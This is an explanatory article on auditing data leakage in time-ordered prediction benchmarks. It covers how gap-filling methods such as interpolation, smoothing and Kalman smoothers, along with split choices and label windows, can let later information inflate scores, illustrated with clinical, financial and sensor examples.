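# Leakage auditing in time-ordered evaluation benchmarks

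## Missing values, prediction time and leakage

A time-ordered benchmark tests how well a model predicts, using dated records such as hospital charts, river levels, economic statistics and the test results of AI systems. The people running the test hide the later part of the record and the model predicts it from the earlier part, so the score should indicate how well the model would predict the real future. Sometimes later information reaches the model anyway, and the score comes out too high. Leakage auditing means finding the ways this happens and measuring how much they raise the score.

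Missing values can cause leakage because whoever decides how to handle them can usually see the whole record. In an invented example, a model must predict every evening whether a hospital patient will need dialysis within a week, using readings of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

| Day of blood sample | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Day the result entered the record |
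|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.9 | 1 March |
| 2 March | 1.0 | 2 March |
| 3 March | no sample | – |
| 4 March | 1.8 | 5 March |
| 5 March | 2.3 | 5 March |

On the evening of 3 March, a forecaster could have known two normal readings and that nobody took blood that day. On the evening of 4 March she knew hardly more, because the new sample was still at the laboratory. An analyst who opens the finished table in June has all four readings and might reasonably fill the blank with 1.4, the average of the readings on either side. That average includes the 4 March reading, so a model that receives 1.4 as the value for 3 March has a sign of kidney trouble two days before it reached the ward.

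Data are time-ordered when each record carries a date and the task depends on the order. The prediction time is when the model is supposed to predict, and the prediction may use only information available by then. The availability time of a value is when anyone could first have known it. This is often later than the time the value describes. For example, a reading for 4 March might not be available until 5 March, and official statistics appear some time after the period they cover.

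Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, called a fill. The 1.4 above is a two-sided fill because it uses values from both sides of the gap. Carry-forward, which repeats the last value observed before the gap, would give 1.0. This is a past-only fill because it uses nothing that became available after the prediction time.

Developers fit a model on training data and score it on separate test data. Where the outcome is yes or no, a common score is the AUC. Pick at random one patient who went on to need dialysis and one who did not; the AUC is the chance that the model ranks the first as the higher risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Inflation is then a simple difference:

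inflation = score with leakage − score of the same model without it

### What counts as leakage

The standard definition of leakage, from Kaufman and colleagues (2012) in *Leakage in data mining*, is the introduction of information about the target (the thing to be predicted) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), an experimental comparison of leakage mechanisms, restates this as information that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. The restatement is easier to apply to time-ordered data because it ties the vague word "legitimately" to a specific time.

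The rule can be written down exactly. Let a(r) be the availability time of record r. The records usable at time t form the set

I(t) = { r : a(r) ≤ t }

and a prediction at time t may depend on I(t) and on no other record. Put differently, if someone altered every record that became available after t, the prediction would have to stay the same.

The rule against using future data applies not only to the patient's inputs but also to the model's fitted parameters and the constants used in data preparation, such as the average used to fill a gap or the range used to rescale a variable. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes an R package for checking leakage, treats preparation steps estimated from future observations as a subtler form of leakage than a bad split of the data. They are harder to spot because a filled-in value of 1.4 in a row dated 3 March looks like any other entry, even if the average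 behind it includes later measurements.

The effect was modest in one study of real records. Chung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MILM*, trained a language model to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of an intensive-care stay. Their database stores two times for each laboratory result and clinical note: when the clinical event happened and when the result reached the system. The model reached an AUC of 0.813 when it used everything with an event time in those 24 hours. Its AUC fell to 0.795 when the team removed results that had not arrived by hour 24, which puts the inflation at about 0.018. Part of that drop may have come from a mismatch with the training records, which included the late results. One of the weakest models in the comparison rose from 0.664 to 0.680, a change within the variation between its training runs.

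### Why values are missing

Statisticians sort missing values into three kinds, following Donald Rubin. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* defines them with probability statements, where M indicates whether a value is missing, X is the observed data and Y is the unobserved values.

Values are missing completely at random when P(M | X, Y) = P(M), meaning that whether a value is missing does not depend on any value, observed or unobserved. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* gives the example of a laboratory backlog.

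Values are missing at random when P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X). The name is confusing because the gaps do follow a pattern, which the observed data explain. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, simulated 100,000 blood pressure readings to show this. Young people without heart disease had an 80% chance of a missing reading, against 10% for elderly people with it. The missing readings were therefore lower overall than the recorded ones, but among people of the same age group and disease status, missing and recorded readings had the same distribution.

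In the remaining case, missing not at random, the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example, body mass index, a doctor is more likely to weigh a patient who looks overweight, so the unrecorded values tend to be lower, even among patients who are otherwise alike.

The data alone can't show that values are missing at random, because a test would need the missing values. Researchers have to argue it from what they know about how the data was collected. Many experiments avoid the question by simulating the missingness. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* cites a systematic review in which 63% of 46 studies of imputation in health records simulated values missing completely at random, the least realistic of the three mechanisms. A fill rule that does well on randomly deleted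 values may do much worse on values that are actually missing from hospital records.

These definitions don't refer to time. The observed data X can include readings from after the gap. A researcher estimating a ward's average creatinine last year can properly use those readings, but a forecaster can use only those available by the prediction time. Whether a fill is statistically biased therefore doesn't determine whether it leaks.

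### When the gap itself is informative

A blood test result may be missing for 3 March because the patient looked well and nobody took blood. If so, the missing value is evidence about the patient, and the forecaster had that evidence that day.

Whether and when a value was recorded can be strong evidence about an outcome. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with the odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. Chung and colleagues deleted every value from their intensive-care records, leaving only what staff had measured and when. A model trained on these records could still learn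 a predictive signal.

Using a gap in this way is legitimate as long as the gap was visible at the prediction time. The finished record can also mislead about what was visible then. On the evening of 4 March, the ward had a sample in progress but no result, and the finished table no longer shows this. When Chung and colleagues included the fact that a late test had taken place but withheld its value, their model's AUC for hospital death was 0.803, compared with 0.795 when they removed all trace of the test. The same information slightly lowered the score on a second task, predicting the length of the stay.

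The usual way to use missing values as predictors is to add a yes-or-no variable that flags each one. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins), models with these flags generally predicted better than models using the other imputation strategies. But the meaning of a missing value can change. If a hospital starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check, a blank no longer means "nothing wrong".

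### Errors that resemble leakage

Such a change in meaning is drift, a change in the data over time, rather than leakage. The old score may have been accurate under the test conditions, which then changed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, similarly distinguish leakage from a model's failure to carry over to a different population. Drift and leakage both appear as disappointing results after deployment, so an auditor cannot tell from those results alone which one occurred.

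A model overfits when it fits accidental patterns in the training data. A clean test exposes this because new records lack those patterns, so the test score falls well below the training score. Leakage damages the test itself, so the two scores may be close.

In work on missing data, the error people most often mistake for leakage is an inaccurate fill. Suppose the patient's true creatinine on 3 March was 1.5. Carry-forward gives 1.0, which is inaccurate but uses only data available that evening. Interpolation gives 1.4, which is closer but relies on a later measurement. The leaking method is more accurate here, which is a reason to be wary of choosing a fill rule by how closely it reconstructs deleted values.

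### Eight types, and how common they are

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than Kaufman does, as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They divide it into eight types in three groups.

| Group | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
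| | Pre-processing on both sets | Imputation or another preparation step uses the whole dataset |
| | Feature selection on both sets | The choice of input variables draws on the test data |
| | Duplicates | The same record sits in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Illegitimate features | An input stands in for the outcome, as when use of blood pressure drugs "predicts" high blood pressure |
| Test data do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | Some test data predate the training data |
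| | Non-independence | The same patients appear in both sets, though the claim concerns new patients |
| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population, such as borderline cases |

Temporal leakage typically results from splitting a time series at random. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, points out that this gives the training data information "from the future". A chronological split, in which all training data precede all test data, prevents temporal leakage. The usual remedy for non-independence is a unit-held-out split, in which no patient, machine, country or other unit appears in both the training and test data.

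Features are often illegitimate because of their timing, too. *REFORMS* cites a sepsis prediction tool from the health technology company Epic whose inputs included antibiotics, which doctors commonly give when they already suspect an infection.

Kapoor and Narayanan classify imputation under pre-processing on both the training and test sets. That category fits an analyst who fills every gap with one average computed over all the data, but it fits the fill of 1.4 less well. If the creatinine patient belongs entirely to the test set and every training record is older, the fill mixes no training data with test data and the split is in chronological order. The prediction for 3 March still depends on a value from 4 March. The closest category is illegitimate features, which Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the particular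 problem. A reviewer who checked only the entries for pre-processing and temporal leakage could miss this leak.

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of published reviews is the usual source for how widespread leakage is, but its count has changed over time and should be cited with a date. The 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, reported 329 affected papers in 17 fields, drawn from 20 reviews. The journal version of August 2023 reported 294 papers in 17 fields, from 22 reviews. In May 2024, the running list on the project's Princeton University website had 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews.

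The fall between the first two versions probably reflects corrections. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review as affected, while the later list counts 16 and 22. Much of the rise since then comes from one review of legal prediction, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews were based on reading the papers without checking the code. The count does not give a rate for science as a whole, since several reviews list only the faulty papers and omit how many were examined. Of the 41 reviews on the 2024 list, ten mention pre-processing on both the training and test sets, and four mention temporal leakage, including Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil war prediction. The list does not separate imputation from other kinds of pre-processing, so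 it does not show how many papers had leakage through imputed values.

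## How filling a gap can bring in later values

Later values can get into a filled cell by two routes. In the direct route, the filling rule uses the later values themselves, as with the creatinine fill of 1.4. In the parameter route, they enter only through the rule's parameters, the constants that an analyst estimates from data before filling anything, such as a column mean or regression coefficients.

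An analyst can estimate every parameter of a gap-filling rule on the training data, which prevents later values from leaking in through the parameters. The rule can still use later values directly, for example by filling Wednesday's gap from Thursday's value.

### Recovering the next value from the fill

Suppose a series stands at 10 on day 1 and 16 on day 3, with no value for day 2. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two readings and gives 13. A model now has to predict day 3 on the evening of day 2, with the values for days 1 and 2 as its inputs. It can do so without knowing anything about the series:

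2 × 13 − 10 = 16

When a gap is filled with the midpoint of the readings on either side, doubling the filled value and subtracting the earlier reading gives the later one. This holds for any series. A linear regression can learn the weights 2 and −1 from a few training rows with the same kind of gap.

How much the model gains depends on how predictable the series is without the fill. In a random walk, each day's value is the previous day's value plus an independent random step with mean zero and variance σ². Day 3 is day 1 plus two unknown steps, so the best forecast from day 1 alone is the day 1 value, and its error has variance 2σ². With the interpolated fill, the error is zero, so the random walk looks perfectly predictable on these rows.

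The same recovery works for longer gaps. Let a be the last value before a gap of k missing days and b the first value after it. Interpolation fills the j-th missing day with

f_j = a + j(b − a)/(k + 1)

and a model can turn this round to get

b = a + (k + 1)(f_j − a)/j

With k = 1 and j = 1, this is the 2f − a of the example. A forecast of b that uses only a has error variance (k + 1)σ², so the leak removes more error when the gap is longer.

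The recovery requires k, which the model can learn from the training data if gaps follow a schedule. For example, a weekly survey stored in a daily table always has six missing days between readings, and share prices have two at most weekends. If gap lengths vary, f_1 − a still equals the average daily change up to the next reading, which gives the direction of the coming move with certainty and its size roughly. The recovery also multiplies any rounding error by (k + 1)/j. A fill rounded to one decimal place can be off by 0.05, so on the first day of a six-day gap the recovered value can be off by 0.35.

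Interpolation is popular because it usually estimates the missing value more accurately than carry-forward does. For day 2 of the random walk, its error variance is σ²/2, against σ² for carry-forward. *TSI-Bench* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 methods for filling gaps in eight real datasets. With a tenth of the values deleted at random, linear interpolation had a lower average error than carry-forward on all eight. Its error was 35% to 44% lower on air-quality, traffic and electricity data and about 19% lower on two sets of intensive-care records.

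### Later values in the parameters

Filling day 2 with the mean of the whole series also uses day 3, but only slightly. If one of n recorded values changes by δ, the mean changes by δ/n. In a series of 1,000 readings, raising day 3 from 16 to 26 would raise the filled value by 0.01. A model couldn't calculate day 3 from the mean without the other 999 values.

The later values can still have an effect together. If the test period supplies a fraction w of all readings, and its mean differs from the training mean by Δ, then the whole-series mean differs from the training mean by wΔ. *Bayesian Imputation with Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff* (Blanchet, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect on an investment test. If a stock does well in the test period, filling its gaps with the mean of the full record raises its filled-in returns in the training period. The investment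 model then favours that stock and scores better in the test as a result. Each fill contains little information about the future, but together the fills for many stocks partly rank them by future performance.

The 1/n argument also fails when n is small. If a patient has four readings, changing the last one moves their mean by a quarter of that change. With only two readings, 10 and 16, the mean is 13, the same as the interpolated value.

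*Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) gives a formal definition that fits the parameter route. A preparation step is a function f(D, Q) that transforms a dataset D using parameters Q. A second function v estimates those parameters from data D′, so Q = v(D′). Leakage is a risk whenever D′ includes the data used for evaluation.

The usual remedy is to estimate fill values from a dataset D′ that excludes the later values. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) averages each variable over the training period and uses that mean to fill every gap in the training, validation and test data. The mean can become inaccurate if the series drifts. An audit that checks only estimated constants would also miss leakage from linear interpolation, which estimates no constants but uses the next observed value to fill a gap.

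Blanchet and colleagues argue against excluding later data completely, because parameters estimated from the training data alone are noisier, especially when many values are missing. Their method estimates mean returns several times, from records that end at different dates, and combines the estimates. It picks the weights that minimise the variance while keeping the look-ahead bias, their term for the distortion due to later data, below a chosen limit.

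Combining later data with the rest to fill a gap makes sense for an analyst who wants good fills and can say how much bias she will accept. It is harder to defend in a benchmark meant to show what a forecaster could have predicted at the time, because the accepted bias becomes part of the score and a live forecaster has no later data.

### What each filling rule uses

The table applies the common rules to the example of 10, a gap and 16.

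| Rule | What it uses to fill day 2 | Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward | The last value before the gap | 10 |
| Backward fill | The first value after the gap | 16 |
| Linear interpolation | The nearest value on each side | 13 |
| Centred three-day smoothing | Every value from day 1 to day 3 | 13 |
| Kalman filter | All values up to day 2 | 10 |
| Kalman smoother | All values in the series | 13 |
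| Nearest neighbours | Values from the most similar rows | Depends on the rows |
| Chained regression | Other columns of the row, with coefficients fitted on many rows | Depends on the columns |
| BRITS, SAITS, CSDI | Everything in the window supplied, on both sides of the gap | Depends on the window |

The figures for the Kalman methods assume a random walk measured without error.

Backward fill is the most obvious of these rules, since it copies the future value into the gap. It can also appear under another name. *The Data Fusion Labeler (dFL)* (Michoski, Waller and colleagues, 2025) describes software for preparing measurements from nuclear fusion experiments. One option, constant edge extension, copies the first or last valid value outward to the edge of the record. This is carry-forward at the end of the record but backward fill at the start, where a model that makes a prediction before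 a sensor's first reading receives that reading as an input. The software also lets users restrict fills to past data.

Centred smoothing replaces each value with an average over a window around it. It affects recorded values as well as gaps, so it can leak later values even in a series with nothing missing. If s is the three-day average around day 2, then the value for day 3 equals 3s minus the values for days 1 and 2. Every smoothed row in the test set contains values from after its own date, and a forecaster benefits from this on every such row it is scored on. Apicella and colleagues discuss a moving average computed before the data are split, and consider the leak minimal because only the first test values reach the training data. That is true of the boundary between the two sets, but it does not account for the leak within the test set when the window is centred. A trailing window,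 which ends on the day in question, avoids that leak.

Michoski and colleagues add that labels can have the same fault, when researchers derive them from smoothed signals that extend past the prediction time.

Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the K rows most similar to the incomplete one and averages their values for the missing variable. An auditor has to check which rows were candidates and which columns determined the similarity, because either can include later data. In a daily table, the most similar row is often the next day's. If day 2 has a gap and day 3 is the most similar row, imputation with K = 1 copies day 3's value into day 2, just as backward fill would.

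Chained regression predicts the missing values in each column from the other columns and repeats the cycle until the filled values stabilize. If the table has a row for each patient and a column for each day, the method uses day 3 like any other column to fill gaps in day 2. The regression may also be fitted on test rows, in which case the filled values can carry information from both later days and the test set.

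Leakage is worst when the regression uses the outcome as a predictor. Statisticians often include the outcome when estimating how variables are related, since leaving it out can weaken the relationship in the filled data. In a prediction benchmark, however, including it puts information about the answer in the model's inputs. Suppose the regression fills a missing creatinine value with 1.2 + 0.9y, where y is 1 if the patient later needed dialysis and 0 otherwise. Every filled value is then either 1.2 or 2.1, and a model can infer the outcome from it. Some versions add random noise to the fills, which weakens the signal but doesn't remove it.

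Apicella and colleagues also warn that the risk is greater when a preparation step depends on the label, though their example is a method that reduces the number of variables. A simple check is to ask whether a hospital could compute the fill for a patient on the ward today. Here it couldn't, because the fill depends on y, which the hospital is trying to predict.

The Kalman methods treat readings as noisy measurements of a hidden state that changes according to a stated model. The filter's estimate for day t uses readings up to day t. The smoother then works backwards from the end of the record and revises every estimate using the later readings. In the random-walk example, the smoother gives the same result as linear interpolation.

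*Bridging Smart Meter Gaps* (Sartipi, Potenciano Menci and colleagues, 2025) also reports nearly equal average errors on household electricity meters, 0.0955 for the smoother and 0.0961 for interpolation. A methods section that mentions only "Kalman imputation" omits what an auditor most needs to know, which is whether the filter or the smoother was used. Even the filter can leak later information if analysts estimated its noise variances from the whole record.

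Neural imputers use even more of the record. BRITS passes a recurrent network over the series in both directions. SAITS uses self-attention, which lets the estimate for one time step draw on all the others. CSDI refines random noise step by step into values that are plausible given the recorded ones. *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* (2025) describes a common two-stage design in which an imputer of this kind fills the gaps and a separate model forecasts from the result. It criticizes this design because errors in the fills carry over into the forecasts. Leakage is the opposite problem, in which the fills are more accurate than was possible at the time.

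A model's name doesn't determine whether a fill is two-sided. In *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, Shabani and Farhani (2026) ran CSDI on past data only. By contrast, Sartipi and colleagues turned forecasting models into two-sided imputers, including time series foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on many different series.

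Each filled value is a weighted average of two model forecasts, one running forwards from the seven days before the gap and the other running backwards from the seven days after it. For a gap of L half-hourly readings, numbered i = 0 to L − 1, the forward forecast has weight (L − 1 − i)/(L − 1) and the backward one i/(L − 1). The first filled value therefore comes entirely from the past and the last one entirely from the future. Someone who knew only that a forecasting model had filled the gaps could easily assume that it used only past readings.

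### Why one filled table is not enough

Interpolation isn't always leakage. A forecaster predicting day 4 on the evening of day 3 can properly use the interpolated value of 13 for day 2, because the day 3 reading of 16 is already in the record. She could not have used 13 on the evening of day 2, before that reading was taken.

The correct fill therefore depends on both the date of the cell and the prediction time. If I(t) is the set of records available by time t, as before, the fill for day s in a prediction made at time t is

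x̂(s, t) = g(s, I(t))

where g is the filling rule. An ordinary table has one entry for each s and no place for t.

In an extended version of the example, day 4 is also missing and day 5 is 12. The rule is to interpolate gaps that have closed and carry the last value forward into gaps that are still open.

| Prediction made on the evening of | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
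| Day 2 | 10 | 10 | | | |
| Day 3 | 10 | 13 | 16 | | |
| Day 4 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 16 | |
| Day 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

An analyst who fills the table once, after the data have been collected, gets only the bottom row. That row is correct for predictions made on day 5 or later. If she uses it for a prediction on day 4, the model receives 14 instead of 16 and can calculate the day 5 value as 2 × 14 − 16 = 12.

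The general solution is to cut the record at each prediction time and then fill the gaps in what remains. Any filling rule is safe inside that window, including BRITS with its backward pass, as long as its parameters were fitted without later data and the window holds only records available by the prediction time. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025), a study of language models as forecasters, fills gaps within the input in this way. It deletes values at random from the input series and compares three treatments: leaving the gaps alone, marking them with a placeholder, and interpolating between the nearest recorded points. Both points come from the input, before the forecast period. A gap that runs to the end of the input has no later point to interpolate from, so it needs to be filled using only earlier values.

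A simpler solution is to use carry-forward everywhere. If values enter the record on the day they describe, the value it fills in for day s uses no data from after day s. That value is then the same for every later prediction time, so one table is enough. However, carry-forward is less accurate for gaps that have already closed, and long runs of repeated values can also help a model recognise a patient.

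Even careful work can get the order of the steps wrong. Du and colleagues tested whether better imputation leads to better forecasts. As they describe it, they filled whole samples before holding out the last five time steps as the forecasting target. Samples of electricity transformer data are 48 hours long, so a gap at hour 43, the last input hour, could have been filled using hours 44 to 48. The target variable was not among the inputs, but an imputer that works across variables could have used its later values to fill the others. Two-sided imputers may therefore have had an advantage in this comparison beyond the quality of their fills. This does not affect the study's main results, which concern imputation itself.

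Gaps in the training rows need to be filled the same way as gaps in the test rows. Suppose an analyst interpolates the training data from the finished table but correctly carries values forward in the test data. The model learns to predict the next value as 2f − a, where f is the filled value and a is the last observed value before it. In the test rows f equals a, so the model predicts no change and may ignore other inputs that would have helped, which makes its score too low.

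### Gaps in the values to be predicted

Some of the values a model is supposed to predict may be missing too. If the analyst fills them by carrying the last recorded value forward, a model that always predicts no change is scored as exactly right on those days.

A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let σ² be the variance of the change from the last recorded value to the next target, and suppose a skilled model can predict a part of that change with variance v. The two models' mean squared errors compare as follows.

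| Target | Model that predicts no change | Skilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | σ² | σ² − v |
| Carried forward | 0 | v |

If a share q of the targets is carried forward, the no-change model has an average error of (1 − q)σ². The skilled model has

(1 − q)(σ² − v) + qv = (1 − q)σ² − (1 − 2q)v

The skilled model's lead over the no-change model shrinks from v to (1 − 2q)v. The lead disappears when half the targets are fills, and above that share the no-change model does better. For example, with σ² = 1, v = 0.2 and q = 0.6, the skilled model has an error of 0.44 and the no-change model 0.40. In hospital data, the share of missing values can be well over half. In the two intensive-care datasets that Du and colleagues used, 79% and 74% of the cells were empty before the researchers deleted any values.

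Carry-forward uses no later value, so it is not strictly leakage. Linear interpolation does use later values. Within a gap, the filled targets lie on a straight line, so a model whose inputs are also interpolated can extend the line and make no error until the gap ends. In both cases, the benchmark partly tests whether the model can imitate the filling rule.

The remedy is to score only recorded values. Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series*, where they forecast the results of 13 common blood tests. Even with this scoring, carry-forward had a normalised error of 0.320, and only three of the eight other methods did better, the best with 0.297. A margin that small could easily have disappeared if the team had filled in the missing targets.

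Scoring only recorded values also has a drawback, because the score then measures performance only at the times when somebody chose to take a sample.

### Dropping incomplete series

Analysts sometimes avoid filling gaps by deleting every series that has them. This can also let in later information if a series must be complete through the test period to be kept.

Suppose a factory has 100 machines, and 20 of them break down during the test period and stop reporting. An analyst who keeps only complete series has 80 machines left, none of which broke down. A model that always predicts "no breakdown" is 100% accurate on these machines, but would have been 80% accurate on the original 100. Later values determined which machines were in the test, even though the model never received those values. The nearest type of leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's list is sampling bias.

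The effect is less obvious when the outcome is a number. Companies that fail drop out of share price records, so those with complete records have done better than average. A model trained only on those companies learns that prices tend to rise, and its predictions look accurate on a test set chosen in the same way.

Whether a selection rule leaks depends on when the analyst could have known that a series qualified. Mehdizavareh and colleagues made their forecasts at the end of the second week of a hospital stay. They excluded shorter stays, which is fine, because a forecaster on day 14 knows who is still in hospital. They also required at least 13 test results in the third week, but nobody could have known on day 14 which patients would meet that requirement.

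The second condition is fairly mild, since one full round of the 13 tests would satisfy it and a forecast can't be scored without some results. But it removes patients who died, went home or stopped needing regular tests soon after the forecast, so the reported errors are for patients who remained under observation.

Du and colleagues kept only stays longer than 48 hours in one of their intensive-care datasets and cut each one to 48 hours. This is a reasonable convenience for testing imputation. But if someone used the same samples to predict deterioration from hour 12, they would be missing the patients who died or left before hour 48, whose condition changed fastest.

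### Separate tests for imputation and forecasting

A method can work well for reconstructing a record but be unsuitable for forecasting, so some recent studies test the two tasks separately. Mehdizavareh and colleagues used the same network design for both but changed which values it could use. For imputation, they hid one recorded value of each blood test per hospital stay and left all other values available, including later ones. For forecasting, they gave the network the first 14 days and hid the following week. They used linear interpolation as a baseline only for imputation and carry-forward only for forecasting.

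The network's normalised error was 0.204 for imputation and 0.297 for forecasting on records from outside the hospital that supplied the training data. The difference doesn't measure leakage, because the forecasts reached up to a week ahead and covered fewer patients. Quoting the imputation error as evidence of forecasting ability would still be a serious mistake.

Whether a data split is appropriate also depends on the task. For one electricity dataset, Du and colleagues used the first ten months for testing and the last 28 for training. This is harmless for filling gaps in an existing record, but it would be temporal leakage in a forecasting benchmark.

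Shabani and Farhani compared both kinds of method together but labelled them clearly. The methods estimated where a driver was looking when a dashboard camera lost sight of the eyes, which tends to happen when the driver turns to check a mirror or look over a shoulder. Ten drivers also wore eye-tracking glasses, which recorded the true direction of gaze during 2,047 real dropouts.

The forecasting methods received only data from before each prediction, in most cases the 60 video frames (about two seconds) before the dropout. The imputers BRITS, SAITS and GP-VAE also received the 60 frames after it, and the study reports them as offline references that a car could not use while driving. The forecasters also did not know how long a dropout would last. They predicted one second at a time and continued from their own predictions if the camera had not recovered.

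The later frames helped little here. The best of the three two-sided imputers had a typical error of 233.4 pixels, compared with 235.4 for the best forecaster that used only earlier tracker data. Shabani and Farhani attribute this to the driver's head being near the forward position both when the camera loses the eyes and when it finds them again. The frames after the gap therefore look much like those before it and give little information about where the driver looked in between.

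## How the split changes what a filled value reveals

What a filled value reveals depends on whether the filling rule uses later values and whether the split puts the filled value in the training or test data. If an analyst interpolates across the boundary between the two, readings from the test period affect the filled values in the training data. Even a carried-forward value, which contains nothing from the future, can raise a score if the same patient appears in both sets.

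### Four ways to divide a record

A chronological split divides a record by date, a unit-held-out split divides it by unit, and a random split assigns each row to the training or test data by chance. A rolling-origin split repeats the chronological split at a series of dates, called forecast origins. At each origin, the model predicts the following period from the data up to that date.

| Split | What separates training from test data | Intended use it matches |
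|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance, row by row | Labelling more rows from the same units and the same period |
| Chronological | One date | Fitting a model once and using it on what comes next |
| Rolling-origin | A series of dates | Forecasting again and again as data accumulate |
| Unit-held-out | The identity of the unit | Applying a model to units that are absent from its training data |

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) used 48 origins, one every Sunday from 23 June 2024 to 18 May 2025. At each origin, every model forecast the next 30 days for 38 houses, which makes 54,720 forecasts per model.

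The training data can grow with each new forecast origin, or keep a fixed length and drop the oldest observations, as *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) explains. With a single origin, each series has only one forecast for each step ahead. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that the errors may then reflect something unusual about that period, such as Christmas sales.

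Whether to split by date or by unit depends on how people will use the model. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, distinguish diagnosis from prognosis. A tool that diagnoses new patients needs to be tested on patients outside the training data, while a split by time is appropriate for a tool that predicts a known patient's future, because it can learn from that patient's past.

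Their invented example shows what goes wrong with a random split. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed barely separates the two groups, so a model tested on new people is right about half the time. With ten records per person and a random split, the model is always right because it identifies each person by their exact speed and looks up the diagnosis. For example, anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second must be the slow healthy person.

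Saeb and colleagues found the same effect in smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. With a random split, the error rate was about 2% even with data from only two people. When the people in the test set were excluded from training, the error rate was 27% with data from two people and about 7% when the model trained on data from 29 others.

A split that holds out units can still leave the same dates in the training and test data. *ProCTI* (2026), an imputation study, divided 12 air-quality stations in Beijing so that no station appeared in more than one part of the data. Stations in one city share much of their weather, so a training station may reveal a good deal about the same hours at a test station. A benchmark for new units in a future period has to separate both units and dates.

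### Filling before or after the split

Filling gaps before splitting the data is a familiar mistake. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of fault diagnosis in bearings, identifies imputation based on the whole dataset as a common flaw. With linear interpolation, the order of filling and splitting has a large effect on gaps that straddle the cut and none on other gaps.

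Suppose a river gauge fails from 29 June to 2 July, and the training period ends on 30 June.

| Day | Part | Reading (cm) | Interpolated before the split | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Training | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 29 June | Training | – | 130 | 120 |
| 30 June | Training | – | 140 | 120 |
| 1 July | Test | – | 150 | 120 |
| 2 July | Test | – | 160 | 120 |
| 3 July | Test | 170 | 170 | 170 |

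The interpolated training data show the river rising by 10 cm a day at the end of June. Nobody could have known this on 30 June, because the rise comes entirely from the reading on 3 July. A model that extends the trend predicts 140 + 3 × 10 = 170 cm for 3 July, which is exactly right.

If the analyst splits first, the training part has no reading after the gap, so she can't interpolate. The test part now starts with two blanks. Software that fills the test part separately may copy 170 backwards into them, which creates a new leak. Carrying forward the 120 from the training data would be better, since a forecaster on 1 July would have had that reading. In a chronological split, information may pass from the training period into the test set, but not the other way.

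Filling gaps separately in the training and test parts still leaves leaks inside the test part. *Leveraging Remote Traffic Data for Local Air Pollutant Estimation* (2026), a study of monitoring sites in London, interpolated gaps of up to four observations within each part. It filled only internal gaps, which have readings on both sides, and dropped rows with no recorded target. Separate filling keeps test readings out of the training data, but a filled value in the test part can still depend on a reading from several hours later.

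Such fills are harmless in an inventory of past events. But *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), a study of meltwater lakes on glaciers, notes that these fills rule out any claim about how early a model could have predicted that a lake would drain.

The type of split determines how many gaps can span a cut between training and test data. A chronological split has one cut, so each series has at most one such gap. With 48 forecast origins, each series can have up to 48, and the analyst must redo the fills at each origin. A random split places cuts throughout each series. If 20% of rows go to the test set, there is a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one of the two readings next to a one-day gap in a training row is in the test set. In a unit-held-out split, interpolation never crosses the cut because both neighbouring readings belong to the same unit, but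 filling with a mean taken over all units does.

### Training labels that resolve in the test period

A training row's label, the outcome to be predicted, can come from the test period even when all the row's inputs are older. In the dialysis example, the model predicts every evening whether a patient will need dialysis during the next seven days. If the test period begins on 1 July, the labels for the last seven evenings of June can depend on what happens in the test period.

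| Date of row | Days that determine its label | What happens to the row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 25 June to 1 July | Stays in the training data |
| 25 June | 26 June to 2 July | The analyst removes it |
| 30 June | 1 July to 7 July | The analyst removes it |
| 1 July | 2 July to 8 July | First test row |

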